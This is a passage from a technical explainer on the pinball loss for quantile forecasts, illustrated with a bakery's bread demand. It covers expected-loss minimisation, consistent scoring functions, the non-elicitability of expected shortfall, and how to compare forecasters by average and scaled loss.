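# The pinball loss for quantile forecasts and its subgradient at zero error

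## What a quantile forecast is and how the pinball loss scores it

A quantile forecast is a number that a future outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. For example, a bakery that wants enough bread on nine days in ten needs to forecast the number of loaves that demand will exceed on only one day in ten. The stated probability, here 0.9, is called the level of the forecast. It is usually written τ (tau) and lies strictly between 0 and 1. The pinball loss is the standard score for a quantile forecast once the outcome is known. It multiplies the distance between forecast and outcome by one weight if the outcome is above the forecast and by another if it is below, and the level determines both weights.

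People ask for quantiles when a single best guess would hide too much. In finance, a quantile is often called value-at-risk, as Gneiting (2010) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Electricity traders want quantiles of tomorrow's wind power. *Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, by Browell, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a contest in which entrants had to supply nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, for each hour's total production in four Swedish regions. Nine quantiles roughly describe the whole distribution. For instance, if they are right, production should fall between the lowest and the highest in about eight hours out of ten.

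### Quantiles of a distribution

Y denotes the outcome before it is observed, and y denotes its observed value. The distribution function F(x) = P(Y ≤ x) gives the probability that the outcome is at most x. It rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. If F has no jumps or flat stretches, it equals τ at exactly one point, which is the τ-quantile. For the bakery, if F(100) = 0.9, then 100 loaves is the 0.9-quantile of demand.

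Jumps and flat stretches do occur, so the general definition uses two inequalities. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, count a number q as a τ-quantile if

P(Y ≤ q) ≥ τ and P(Y ≥ q) ≥ 1 − τ.

There can be more than one τ-quantile if F has a flat stretch. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 loaves. F reaches 0.9 at 90 and stays there until 100, so every number from 90 to 100 inclusive satisfies both inequalities at τ = 0.9. The τ-quantiles always form a closed, bounded interval (usually a single point), and the outcome has zero probability of falling strictly inside it. When a single number is needed, the convention is to take the smallest, here 90.

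A jump in F, by contrast, makes one number the quantile at many levels. Suppose the bakery also offers a wedding cake that nobody orders on 40% of days. F then jumps from 0 to 0.4 at zero, so zero is a τ-quantile for every level τ up to 0.4. A value with positive probability, like zero here, is called an atom. Because of atoms, "at or below with probability τ" sometimes has to mean "at or below with probability at least τ".

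A quantile depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away that probability lies. If demand on the bakery's busiest days were 1,000 loaves instead of 120, the mean would rise sharply, but the 0.9-quantile would stay at 100. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, calls quantiles "inherently local" for this reason.

A quantile forecast q is an estimate of the τ-quantile of an outcome not yet seen. The forecaster does not know F, and usually bases q on available information, such as the weekday or the weather. F is then the distribution of the outcome given that information, so the correct forecast changes from day to day.

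### The loss

The error is the outcome minus the forecast, u = y − q. A positive error means that the outcome came in above the forecast and a negative one that it came in below. The pinball loss, ρ(u), has two cases:

- ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0;
- ρ(u) = (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

The loss can also be written as ρ(u) = max(τu, (τ − 1)u). For a positive error, τu is positive and (τ − 1)u is negative, so the maximum is τu. For a negative error the signs swap, so the maximum is (τ − 1)u, which equals (1 − τ)|u|.

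If the forecast at level 0.9 is 100 loaves and customers want 120, the error is 20 and the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If they want 80, the error is −20 and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Forecasting 20 loaves too few therefore gives nine times the loss of forecasting 20 too many. The table gives the loss for the same forecast of 100 at three levels.

| Outcome | Error u | Loss at τ = 0.1 | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.9 |
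|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Demand should exceed a good 0.9-quantile forecast on about one day in ten, so the higher rate applies rarely and the lower rate most of the time. Lowering the forecast reduces the loss a little on the many days when demand is below it, but increases the loss by more on the few days when demand is above it. The τ-quantile minimises the expected loss. Even that forecast has a loss on almost every day, because demand seldom matches it exactly, so a single day's loss is little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

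The graph of the loss against the error is a tilted V with its point at the origin. The right arm has slope τ and the left arm has slope τ − 1, which is negative, so the loss rises as the error moves away from zero in either direction. At τ = 0.9 the right arm is steep and the left arm is almost flat, and at τ = 0.1 the graph is the mirror image. The slope jumps by 1 at the origin at every quantile level, and this corner is called the kink.

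Some elementary properties follow from the formula.

- The loss is never negative, because τ and τ − 1 have opposite signs and so one of τu and (τ − 1)u is always at least zero.
- It is zero only at zero error, because neither arm of the V is flat when τ lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- It is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph. The maximum of two straight lines always has this shape.
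- Its slope never exceeds max(τ, 1 − τ) in size, because the two arms have no other slopes. Moving a 0.9-quantile forecast by one loaf changes the loss by at most 0.9.
- It comes in the units of the outcome (loaves, megawatts), because it multiplies an error in those units by a pure number.
- At τ = 0.5 it is half the absolute error, because both rates equal one half.

That last case corresponds to the median, the 0.5-quantile. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) describes the other quantiles as the values that minimize a sum of asymmetrically weighted absolute errors.

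The bound on the slope is useful when the outcome has no finite mean. The expected pinball loss can then be infinite for every forecast, which makes comparing expected losses meaningless. But the losses of two forecasts still differ by at most max(τ, 1 − τ) times the distance between the forecasts. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) uses this bound, with a modified pinball loss, in a proof that does not require the outcome to have a finite mean.

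The pinball loss grows in proportion to the error on each side of zero, which limits the influence of extreme outcomes. From the second-to-last row of the table to the last, the error grows from 20 to 100 and the loss grows fivefold with it, whereas the squared error would grow twenty-five-fold, from 400 to 10,000. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason that forecasts fitted with the pinball loss are generally more robust to outliers than forecasts fitted with squared error. However, someone for whom a miss of 100 is far more than five times as bad as a miss of 20 may want a score that reacts more strongly to large errors.

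### The level as a ratio of costs

The two rates have a direct reading in money. Suppose each unit by which the forecast falls short of the outcome costs a, and each unit by which it overshoots costs b. The total cost is au for a positive error and b|u| for a negative one. Divide both rates by a + b and they become a/(a + b) and b/(a + b), which add up to one, just as τ and 1 − τ do. So

cost = (a + b) × ρ(u), with τ = a/(a + b).

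The factor a + b is the same for every forecast, so it does not affect which forecast has the lowest expected cost. Minimising expected cost is therefore the same problem as minimising expected pinball loss at level a/(a + b).

Suppose the bakery loses €1.80 in profit on each loaf it could have sold but did not have, and €0.20 on each loaf left over. Then τ = 1.80/2.00 = 0.9. With 100 loaves on the shelf, a demand of 120 costs €36 and a demand of 80 costs €4, twice the pinball losses of 18 and 2. If margins are thinner, so that a missed sale costs €0.80 and a leftover loaf €1.20, τ drops to 0.4, and the bakery should plan to run short on about six days out of ten.

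Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand. In *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand*, van der Haar, Willems and colleagues (2026) give the standard solution, which is to order the quantile of demand at level a/(a + b), given whatever is known about the day. They also note that a shop that runs out sees its sales but never learns the full demand. If 120 customers come for 100 loaves, the till records 100, so the error appears to be 0 instead of 20 and the loss 0 instead of 18. A model trained on such records with the ordinary pinball loss would tend to order too little on the days that matter most when the level is high. They propose a different loss that uses the known order quantities.

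Conversely, scoring forecasts at level τ treats a unit of shortfall as τ/(1 − τ) times as bad as a unit of overshoot, which is nine times as bad at τ = 0.9 and ninety-nine times at τ = 0.99. Users may want to check whether that ratio fits their business.

The cost of an error need not be proportional to the error in the forecast quantity. In slides titled *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, Gneiting gives the example of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm. Power grows with the cube of the speed until the turbines reach their maximum output. If the forecast was too low, the operator sells the surplus energy at a loss; if it was too high, the operator has to buy the deficit on the spot market. The costs are then proportional to errors in power, not speed. The best forecast of speed is still a quantile, at the level set by the two costs, because converting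 speed to power never reverses the order of two values. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, calls the losses in this wider family "generalized piecewise linear". The pinball loss is the member of the family that doesn't transform the outcome.

### Origins, names and signs

The symmetric case is by far the oldest. In the 18th century Boscovich, and later Laplace, fitted a line to data by minimising the sum of absolute errors while holding the mean error at zero. Edgeworth dropped that constraint in 1888. Koenker, who tells this history, also traces asymmetric linear loss back at least to Edgeworth. Gneiting cites two 1960s works on decision theory, by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Ferguson, for the fact that a quantile minimises the expected value of this loss.

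*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) made the loss well known. Minimising the loss over a single number gives a sample quantile. Bassett and Koenker minimised it over linear functions of explanatory variables, which lets the quantile vary with those variables, and recovered the old method of least absolute errors as a special case. Koenker recalls no earlier sign that anyone thought such models worth considering for quantiles other than the median.

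The pinball loss has several names because several fields use it. Quantile loss, check loss and tick loss are common, and "linlin" and "hinge" also appear in Gneiting's slides. The name "hinge" is best avoided because in machine learning the hinge loss is usually a different function, used for classification.

A more serious problem is that sources define the error with opposite signs. Koenker defines it as outcome minus forecast, the convention used here. Gneiting's 2010 paper uses forecast minus outcome, and its formula, with x for the forecast, y for the outcome and α for the level, is (1(x ≥ y) − α)(x − y), where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 120 at level 0.9, this gives the correct loss, (0 − 0.9) × (−20) = 18. Using forecast minus outcome as u in max(τu, (τ − 1)u) instead gives 2, which is the loss for the 0.1-quantile.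 Checking one such number by hand is an easy way to catch this mistake in software.

Authors also differ over which case covers an error of exactly zero. Koenker's formula puts it with the positive errors, while van der Haar and colleagues put it with the negative ones. The loss is zero either way, but the first choice suggests a slope of τ there and the second a slope of τ − 1.

That ambiguity will matter for a combined forecast, which is a weighted average of several forecasters' quantiles at the same level. Browell and colleagues, for example, built one from two wind power models. Methods that learn the weights one outcome at a time use the slope of the loss to set the direction of each update, but the loss has no single slope at the kink, where the outcome equals the combined forecast.

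## Why the true quantile minimises the expected loss

The pinball loss for a single outcome has a kink at zero error. But a forecaster has to choose q before knowing the outcome Y, and so minimises the expected loss, L(q) = E[ρ(Y − q)]. If Y has a continuous distribution, averaging removes the kink, and L has a simple slope.

### The slope of the expected loss

Suppose the forecast rises from q to q + h, where h is small and positive. If the outcome is at or below q, the forecast was already high enough and now overshoots by h more, so the loss rises by (1 − τ)h. This happens with probability F(q). If the outcome is above q + h, the shortfall shrinks by h and the loss falls by τh. This happens with a probability close to 1 − F(q). Outcomes between q and q + h change the loss by less than h, and their probability shrinks to zero along with h, so they do not affect the slope. The expected change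 is therefore

(1 − τ)h × F(q) − τh × (1 − F(q)) = (F(q) − τ)h,

and dividing by h gives the slope:

L′(q) = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the expected loss is negative when F(q) is less than τ and positive when F(q) is greater, so the τ-quantile minimises the loss.

Suppose the bakery's demand is at most 92 loaves on 80 days in 100. At level 0.9, raising the forecast from 92 to 93 adds 0.1 to the loss on about 80 of those days and subtracts 0.9 on about 20. The total loss changes by 8 − 18 = −10 over 100 days, or −0.1 per day, which matches 0.8 − 0.9. At 100 loaves, raising the forecast by one leaves the total loss unchanged, because the 0.1 added on 90 days offsets the 0.9 subtracted on 10.

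Adding up the slope between the true quantile q* and some other forecast q gives the excess loss, the price of being wrong. *Colorful Pinball*, a paper on prediction sets with coverage guarantees, writes it in the form

L(q) − L(q*) = ∫ (F(t) − τ) dt, with t running from q* to q,

as part of a proof in *Colorful Pinball* (2025). The integral is an area, the one between the graph of F and a horizontal line at height τ. To the right of q* the graph is on or above the line, so the area counts as positive. To the left it is on or below the line, but the integral then runs backwards, which makes the result positive again.

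The formula holds for every distribution, continuous or not, because it already holds for each single outcome:

ρ(y − q) − ρ(y − q*) = ∫ (1(y ≤ t) − τ) dt, with the same limits.

Suppose q is above q*. If y is below both forecasts, the integrand is 1 − τ throughout and the integral is (1 − τ)(q − q*), the added loss from a larger overshoot. If y is above both, the integral is −τ(q − q*), the reduction in loss from a smaller shortfall. If y is between them, the integrand is −τ for t below y and 1 − τ for t above y. Taking expected values replaces 1(y ≤ t) with F(t), which completes the proof.

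### How flat the minimum is

For a standard normal outcome, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected loss has a closed form. It is φ(q) + q(Φ(q) − τ), where φ is the density and Φ the distribution function. At τ = 0.9 it takes these values:

| Forecast q | Probability that Y ≤ q | Slope of L | Expected loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.400 | 0.3989 | 0.2234 |
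| 1 | 0.841 | −0.059 | 0.1833 | 0.0078 |
| 1.28 (true quantile) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.1755 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.1793 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.077 | 0.2085 | 0.0330 |

The outcome exceeds a forecast of 1.5 only 6.7% of the time instead of 10%, which is a third too rarely. Yet the expected loss is only about 2% above the minimum. The curve is this flat because its slope starts from zero at q* and grows at the rate of the density there, f(q*). Close to the minimum,

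excess loss ≈ ½ f(q*) (q − q*)²,

so halving the distance to the true quantile cuts the excess to about a quarter. High quantiles usually lie where the density is low, which makes the curve flatter still. Telling a good 0.99-quantile forecast from a slightly wrong one can take a great many outcomes. Curvature also affects how fast stochastic methods close in on the quantile.

The curve is also asymmetric. A forecast 0.5 below the true quantile has an excess loss of about 0.027, while one 0.5 above it has an excess loss of about 0.018, because more probability lies on the lower side.

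The density determines how close a forecast with a small excess loss must be to the true quantile. If the density is at least c everywhere between q* and q, the excess is at least ½c(q − q*)², so the forecast is within √(2 × excess/c) of the true quantile. Steinwart and Christmann prove more general inequalities of this kind, called self-calibration inequalities, for forecasts that depend on explanatory variables. Where the density is close to zero, the bound is of little use because a forecast can be far from q* and still have almost no excess loss.

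The probability at or below the forecast is easier to pin down. If the density never exceeds M, then F(q) cannot move away from τ without building up area on the way, and

(F(q) − τ)² ≤ 2M × excess loss.

For the normal outcome, M is 0.399, so an excess of 0.0038 implies that F(q) is within about 0.055 of 0.9. The actual gap at q = 1.5 is 0.033.

### Jumps, flat stretches and infinite means

If the outcome has atoms, the expected loss has a kink at each one, with separate left and right slopes. Raising the forecast slightly from q increases the overshoot for every outcome at or below q, so the right slope is P(Y ≤ q) − τ, as before. Lowering the forecast slightly turns an outcome equal to q into a shortfall, so it counts with the outcomes above q, and the left slope is P(Y < q) − τ. The two slopes differ by P(Y = q), the probability of the atom.

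L is convex, because it is an average of convex functions. A convex function has its minimum wherever the left slope is at most zero and the right slope at least zero:

P(Y < q) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ q).

A forecast q minimises the expected loss when the left slope at q, P(Y < q) − τ, is at most zero and the right slope, P(Y ≤ q) − τ, is at least zero. These conditions define a τ-quantile, since P(Y < q) ≤ τ is equivalent to P(Y ≥ q) ≥ 1 − τ. For example, if nobody orders a wedding cake on 40% of days, the slopes at zero for level 0.3 are −0.3 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so zero is the best forecast.

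If F is flat at height τ, L is flat at its minimum, so more than one forecast minimises it. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and take τ = 0.8. F equals 0.8 between 4 and 5, so the slope of L is zero there, and every forecast from 4 to 5 inclusive has the minimum expected loss of 0.4. Forecasts of 3 and 6 both have an expected loss of 0.6.

If the mean is infinite, the expected loss is too, but the area formula still gives the expected difference in loss between two forecasts. For example, if P(Y > x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1, the 0.9-quantile is 10. Forecasting 20 instead of 10 increases the loss on average by 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, and forecasting 5 instead of 10 increases it by ln 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19.

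In practice this amounts to subtracting from the loss a term that depends only on the outcome, such as the loss of some fixed reference forecast. That changes no comparison between forecasts. Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich (2021), in *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression*, list two such variants of the pinball loss, one of which is

(1(y ≤ q) − τ)q − 1(y ≤ q)y.

The outcome enters this variant only when it is at or below the forecast, so a heavy lower tail can still make the expected loss infinite, but a heavy upper tail cannot. The variant can also be negative, which is one reason to prefer the ordinary form when the outcome has a finite mean.

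### Consistent scoring functions and proper scoring rules

A scoring function, or loss, takes a single-number forecast q and an outcome y. It is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as the mean or a quantile, if reporting the true feature minimises the expected loss for every distribution in a given class. It is strictly consistent if only true values of the feature do so. Gneiting states that the pinball loss is strictly consistent for the τ-quantile among distributions with a finite mean. This holds even when several forecasts tie for the lowest expected loss, because all of them are τ-quantiles.

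This sense of "consistent" comes from the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who wrote in 1985 that forecasters work under a "directive", such as to forecast the mean, and that the evaluation should match it. A loss that is consistent for one directive can therefore be useless for another.

A scoring rule takes a whole forecast distribution and an outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the distribution they believe in. Gneiting notes that earlier authors often used "proper" for both ideas, and some still do. For example, *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any loss that the true quantiles minimise.

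Every consistent scoring function yields a proper scoring rule. With the pinball loss, for example, the rule scores a forecast distribution G by applying the loss to its τ-quantile. If the outcome follows F, the τ-quantile of F has an expected loss no higher than the τ-quantile of G, so reporting F is at least as good as reporting G.

The resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on G only through one quantile. If the outcome is standard normal, a forecaster who says it will certainly be 1.28 gets the same score at level 0.9 as one who reports the correct distribution. More generally, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) note in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that a strictly consistent scoring function does not yield a strictly proper scoring rule when different distributions can share the same feature.

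### What a mismatched loss does

Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly an evaluation can go wrong when the loss does not fit the quantity the forecasters were asked for. They forecast a volatile daily asset value, the square of a normal variable with mean zero, whose variance changes from day to day and is higher after large movements. The "statistician" knows how the data arise and reports the true mean for each day. The long-run average is 1, but the "optimist" says 5 every day and the "pessimist" says 0.05. Gneiting scored these three over 100,000 days with four common losses, then added "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but reports whichever number is best for the loss in use.

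| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, the statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist does best on two of the losses and the optimist on one, though both ignore the data.

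The absolute error is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5, so the second column of scores tests median forecasts. The distribution is strongly skewed, and each day's median is only 0.455 times the mean. The value falls at or below the mean on 68% of days, so by reporting the mean, Mr. Bayes was in effect forecasting the 0.68-quantile instead of the 0.5-quantile. The pessimist's constant forecast, close to zero, scored very slightly better. When Mr. Bayes reports the median instead, his score drops to 0.86 and he clearly beats the pessimist.

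When the error is divided by the outcome, as in this column, a smaller forecast is always better in expectation, so Mr. Bayes reports 0.0000000001. That number is useless as a prediction, but its score is only 1.00, because missing the outcome by almost all of its value is a 100% error. Businesses use this loss widely, usually averaged and called the mean absolute percentage error, and it can favour severe underforecasts.

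The simulation is deliberately extreme, since few real series are this skewed. When a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal and much of the problem disappears. But at levels such as 0.9, the quantile differs from the mean even for a normal outcome, so scoring a 0.9-quantile forecast by absolute or squared error is a mistake. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which loss will apply or which feature of the distribution to report, and in the second case using a loss consistent for that feature.

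### Features that no loss can elicit

A feature of a distribution is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent loss. Quantiles and the mean (through squared error) are elicitable, but expected shortfall is not.

The expected shortfall at level τ is the average outcome in the upper tail, the highest 1 − τ of the distribution. (When high outcomes are good, as with profits, risk managers use the lower tail instead.) At level 0.9, it is the bakery's average demand on the busiest tenth of days. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how large the outcomes in that tail are, so banks and their regulators have a strong interest in it. Ziegel notes in *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was weighing a move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall.

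The proof that it is not elicitable uses a test due to Osband. If an elicitable feature has the value t under two different distributions, it must also have the value t under their equal mixture, where a fair coin toss decides which distribution generates the outcome. The expected loss under the mixture is the average of the two separate expected losses, and t minimises both, so t also minimises the average.

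Expected shortfall fails the test. Gneiting gives a general construction, and loaves of bread can fill it in:

- Bakery A sells 50 loaves with probability 0.9, 80 with probability 0.05 and 120 with probability 0.05. Its expected shortfall at level 0.9 is the average of 80 and 120, which is 100.
- Bakery B sells 90 loaves with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its expected shortfall is also 100.
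- If a coin toss decides which bakery's demand arises, the busiest tenth consists of 120 loaves with probability 0.025, 100 with probability 0.05 and 90 with probability 0.025. The average is 102.5.

A strictly consistent loss would need its expected value to be lowest at 100 for both bakeries and at 102.5 for the mixture, which is impossible. Quantiles don't have this problem, because if at most τ of the probability lies below t and at least τ lies at or below it under both distributions, then t is also a τ-quantile of any mixture of the two. Ziegel extends the negative result to every spectral risk measure (a weighted average of such tail means) except the plain mean.

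Expected shortfall is nevertheless closely tied to the pinball loss. From a lemma of Fissler and colleagues it follows that

lowest expected pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (expected shortfall − mean).

The expected loss is smallest at the quantile, and its minimum value is 1 − τ times the difference between the expected shortfall and the mean. For the standard normal outcome at τ = 0.9, the expected shortfall is 1.755 and the mean is 0, which gives the 0.1755 in the table of expected losses. This suggests scoring the quantile and expected shortfall together. Fissler and Ziegel proved that the pair has strictly consistent losses, even though the expected shortfall alone has none.

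The original conditions were too weak in some cases where forecasters may submit only certain pairs of quantile and expected shortfall. *Supplement to "Erratum: Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle"* (2019) gives a loss that meets those conditions but favours a false pair. For an outcome that is always zero, the loss is −2 for the correct pair (0, 0) and −11.61 for the false pair (2, −1.8). The original result still holds when forecasters may submit any pair in the right order. Expected shortfall can therefore be evaluated, but only alongside a quantile and with more care than a quantile needs.

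### The whole family of consistent quantile losses

The pinball loss is one of many losses that the τ-quantile minimises. Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 characterised them all, and Gneiting summarises the result. Under mild smoothness conditions, a loss is consistent for the τ-quantile if and only if it has the form

S(q, y) = (1(q ≥ y) − τ)(g(q) − g(y)),

where g is a function that never decreases. If g is strictly increasing and g(Y) has a finite mean, the loss is strictly consistent. Choosing g(x) = x gives the pinball loss. These are the generalized piecewise linear losses that came up with the wind farm, where g converted wind speed to power.

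One direction of the proof assumes that g is strictly increasing. S is then the ordinary pinball loss for forecasting g(Y) with g(q). Because an increasing function preserves order, the τ-quantile of g(Y) is g applied to the τ-quantile of Y. The τ-quantile of Y therefore also minimises the expected value of S.

The other direction relies on a device from Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. Take an outcome that equals a with probability τ and a larger number b with probability 1 − τ. Every number between a and b is then a τ-quantile, so a consistent loss must have the same expected value at all of them. Writing S′ for the slope of the loss in the forecast, this means

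τ S′(q, a) + (1 − τ) S′(q, b) = 0, or S′(q, a)/(1 − τ) = −S′(q, b)/τ.

The left side of the second equation does not involve b and the right side does not involve a, so both must equal a function h(q) of the forecast alone. The slope of the loss is then (1 − τ)h(q) when the outcome is below the forecast and −τh(q) when it is above. Integrating from zero loss at q = y gives the formula, with h as the slope of g.

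For positive outcomes, g(x) = log x makes the loss depend only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so forecasting 200 when 100 occurs gives the same loss as forecasting 20 when 10 occurs. This may be sensible when scoring one forecaster on both large and small shops. A bounded g keeps the expected loss finite for every distribution, and Gneiting uses this to show that quantiles are elicitable without any condition on the mean.

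Environmental scientists often apply a loss to transformed forecasts and outcomes. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) analyses this practice. Taking logarithms first leaves the τ-quantile as the best forecast under the pinball loss, but under squared error it changes the best forecast from the mean to the geometric mean.

### Elementary losses

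Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, break the whole family down into very simple pieces. Each piece belongs to a threshold θ (theta) and has only three possible values:

- 1 − τ if y ≤ θ < q, so that the forecast is above the threshold and the outcome is not;
- τ if q ≤ θ < y, so that the outcome is above the threshold and the forecast is not;
- 0 if forecast and outcome are on the same side.

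Such an elementary loss scores a yes-or-no decision. In Ehm and colleagues' example, a bettor can place a stake on the outcome exceeding θ. If the stake is €1 and the payout is €10, betting is worthwhile on average when the chance of winning is above one in ten, which is the same as the 0.9-quantile being above θ. Compared with a person with perfect foresight, someone who bets and loses is €1 worse off, and someone who passes up a winning bet is €9 worse off. Divided by 10, these regrets are 0.1 and 0.9, the two non-zero values of the elementary loss at level 0.9.

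Kim and colleagues describe a hospital that can add capacity at cost C or risk a larger cost K if the number of patients exceeds its present capacity θ. It should expand if the quantile at level 1 − C/K is above θ. If C is a tenth of K, the relevant quantile is again the 0.9-quantile.

Every consistent quantile loss is a weighted integral of elementary losses over all thresholds. The function g sets the weights, which are larger where g rises more steeply. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally. With a forecast of 100 loaves and a demand of 120, every threshold from 100 to 120 leads to a wrong decision with a loss of 0.9, so the total loss is 20 × 0.9 = 18.

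This also gives a second reading of the excess loss. At a single threshold t, being above it instead of below changes the expected elementary loss by

(1 − τ)F(t) − τ(1 − F(t)) = F(t) − τ,

the same expression as the slope of L. A forecast q that differs from q* takes the wrong side at every threshold between them, and adding up the cost of those decisions produces the area formula.

A single elementary loss is consistent but not strictly consistent, because for any outcome it gives the same value to all forecasts on the same side of its threshold. It is still order-sensitive, meaning that of two forecasts on the same side of the true quantile, the nearer one never has the higher expected loss. Every loss in the family is built from elementary losses, so it has this property too. When two forecasts are on opposite sides of the quantile, which one has the lower expected loss can depend on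 the choice of g. This is one reason rankings of forecasters can depend on the loss.

### Several quantiles at once

To score quantiles at several levels, one can add up a consistent loss for each, with any positive weights. The sum is lowest when every term is lowest. Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under regularity conditions (including one added in the 2019 supplement), every strictly consistent loss for a set of quantiles is a sum of consistent losses for the single quantiles. A set of several means, by contrast, also has strictly consistent losses that are not sums of losses for the single means.

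Adding a seemingly harmless term to the pinball loss can move the minimum away from the true quantile. Suppose an organiser collects forecasts of the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, adds their pinball losses, and includes a penalty of 0.02 per unit of distance between them to encourage sharp forecasts. For a continuous outcome, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the upper forecast q is F(q) − 0.9 + 0.02, which is zero at the 0.88-quantile. The best lower forecast likewise moves to the 0.12-quantile. Forecasters now minimise their expected loss by reporting an interval that contains 76% of outcomes instead of 80%.

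### What singles out the pinball loss

The true quantile minimises the expected value of many losses, and the pinball loss is popular among them partly because it depends only on the error y − q. For a loss in this family to have that property, g(q) − g(y) must depend only on the difference between q and y, so g, which never decreases, must be a straight line. Up to a constant factor, the pinball loss is therefore the only consistent quantile loss that penalises a miss of 20 loaves equally whether demand is 100 or 1,000. That suits the bakery, where each loaf has the same margin, but not the wind farm operator.

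Convexity is the more important property for computation. When the forecast q is above the outcome y, a loss in the family is (1 − τ)(g(q) − g(y)), which is convex in q only if g is convex there. When q is below y, the loss is τ(g(y) − g(q)), which is convex only if g is concave there. Because the outcome could be anywhere in its range, g would have to be both convex and concave everywhere, and only a straight line is both. The pinball loss is therefore the only member of the family, again up to a constant factor, that is convex in the forecast for every outcome.

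The pinball loss is convex, so any local minimum of its average over a data set is also a global minimum. This remains true when the forecast is a weighted average of several forecasters' quantiles and we are fitting the weights. Without convexity, a method that moves downhill step by step can get stuck at a point that is not the global minimum. The elementary losses are an extreme case because they are flat except for a jump, so their slope gives no direction to move in.

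## Comparing forecasters with average pinball loss

Nobody can compute a forecaster's expected loss in practice, because nobody knows the true distribution of the outcome. The usual substitute is the average loss over n past cases:

L̄ = (ρ(y₁ − q₁) + … + ρ(yₙ − qₙ)) / n.

Over many similar cases, a forecaster's average pinball loss gets close to the expected loss, so the forecaster with the lower average is probably better. How probable this is depends on which cases were averaged and how much the losses vary between them.

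### The same cases for everyone

Suppose two equally good forecasters of bread demand each have an expected loss of 3 on weekdays and 6 at weekends. One forecasts only on weekdays and averages 3. The other forecasts every day and averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 6)/7 = 3.86, which looks 29% worse. Scoring both on weekdays alone removes the difference.

Forecasting programs leave gaps too, usually because they crash or run out of time. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) give a program the score of a simple baseline wherever it fails. If a model was trained on some of a task's data, it receives the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, on that task. Developers report these overlaps themselves. Both rules substitute another model's score, which could distort the ranking. To check the second rule, the team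 dropped the 10 tasks with reported overlaps and left out one model that had too many of them. The ranking of the remaining models stayed the same.

### Skill scores and units

An average loss of 3 loaves means little by itself. A skill score compares it with the average loss of a baseline on the same cases:

skill = 1 − L̄ / L̄(baseline).

If the baseline's average loss is 4, the skill is 25%. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill. On a single data set, dividing by the baseline's average cannot change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every forecaster.

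Dividing each day's loss by that day's baseline loss or demand before averaging gives some outcomes more weight than others, so the true quantile is generally no longer the best forecast. Gneiting's simulation showed this problem with percentage errors.

Averaging over several series raises the question of units. Suppose a large shop and a small one use the same two forecasters, with these average losses in loaves:

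| | Large shop | Small shop | Plain average | Scaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20 | 1 | 10.5 | 0.35 |
| Forecaster B | 21 | 0.5 | 10.75 | 0.23 |

B's loss is 5% higher than A's at the large shop and half of A's at the small one, but A has the lower plain average. The last column divides each shop's loss by the typical week-to-week change in its demand (100 loaves at the large shop and 2 at the small one) before averaging, and there B has the lower average.

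Real series can differ in size by even more. In an experiment on COVID-19 hospitalisations, Kim and colleagues rounded the numbers to multiples of 2 for Rhode Island and of 500 for the United States. A plain average over their series would mostly reflect the national series and the largest states, so they divided the loss for each series by that series' highest observed value.

Shchur and colleagues' scale is the average absolute change from one season to the next, such as from one Monday to the following Monday, in the data available before the forecast. Forecasters know this number in advance, so it does not affect which forecast is best. It can fail for series that rarely change, such as sales of a cake that few people order, because the divisor is close to zero and a single error can outweigh all the others.

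A company that owns both shops and loses the same amount on every misjudged loaf should use the plain average. Someone choosing a method for shops of unknown size will probably learn more from the scaled average.

### Testing a difference

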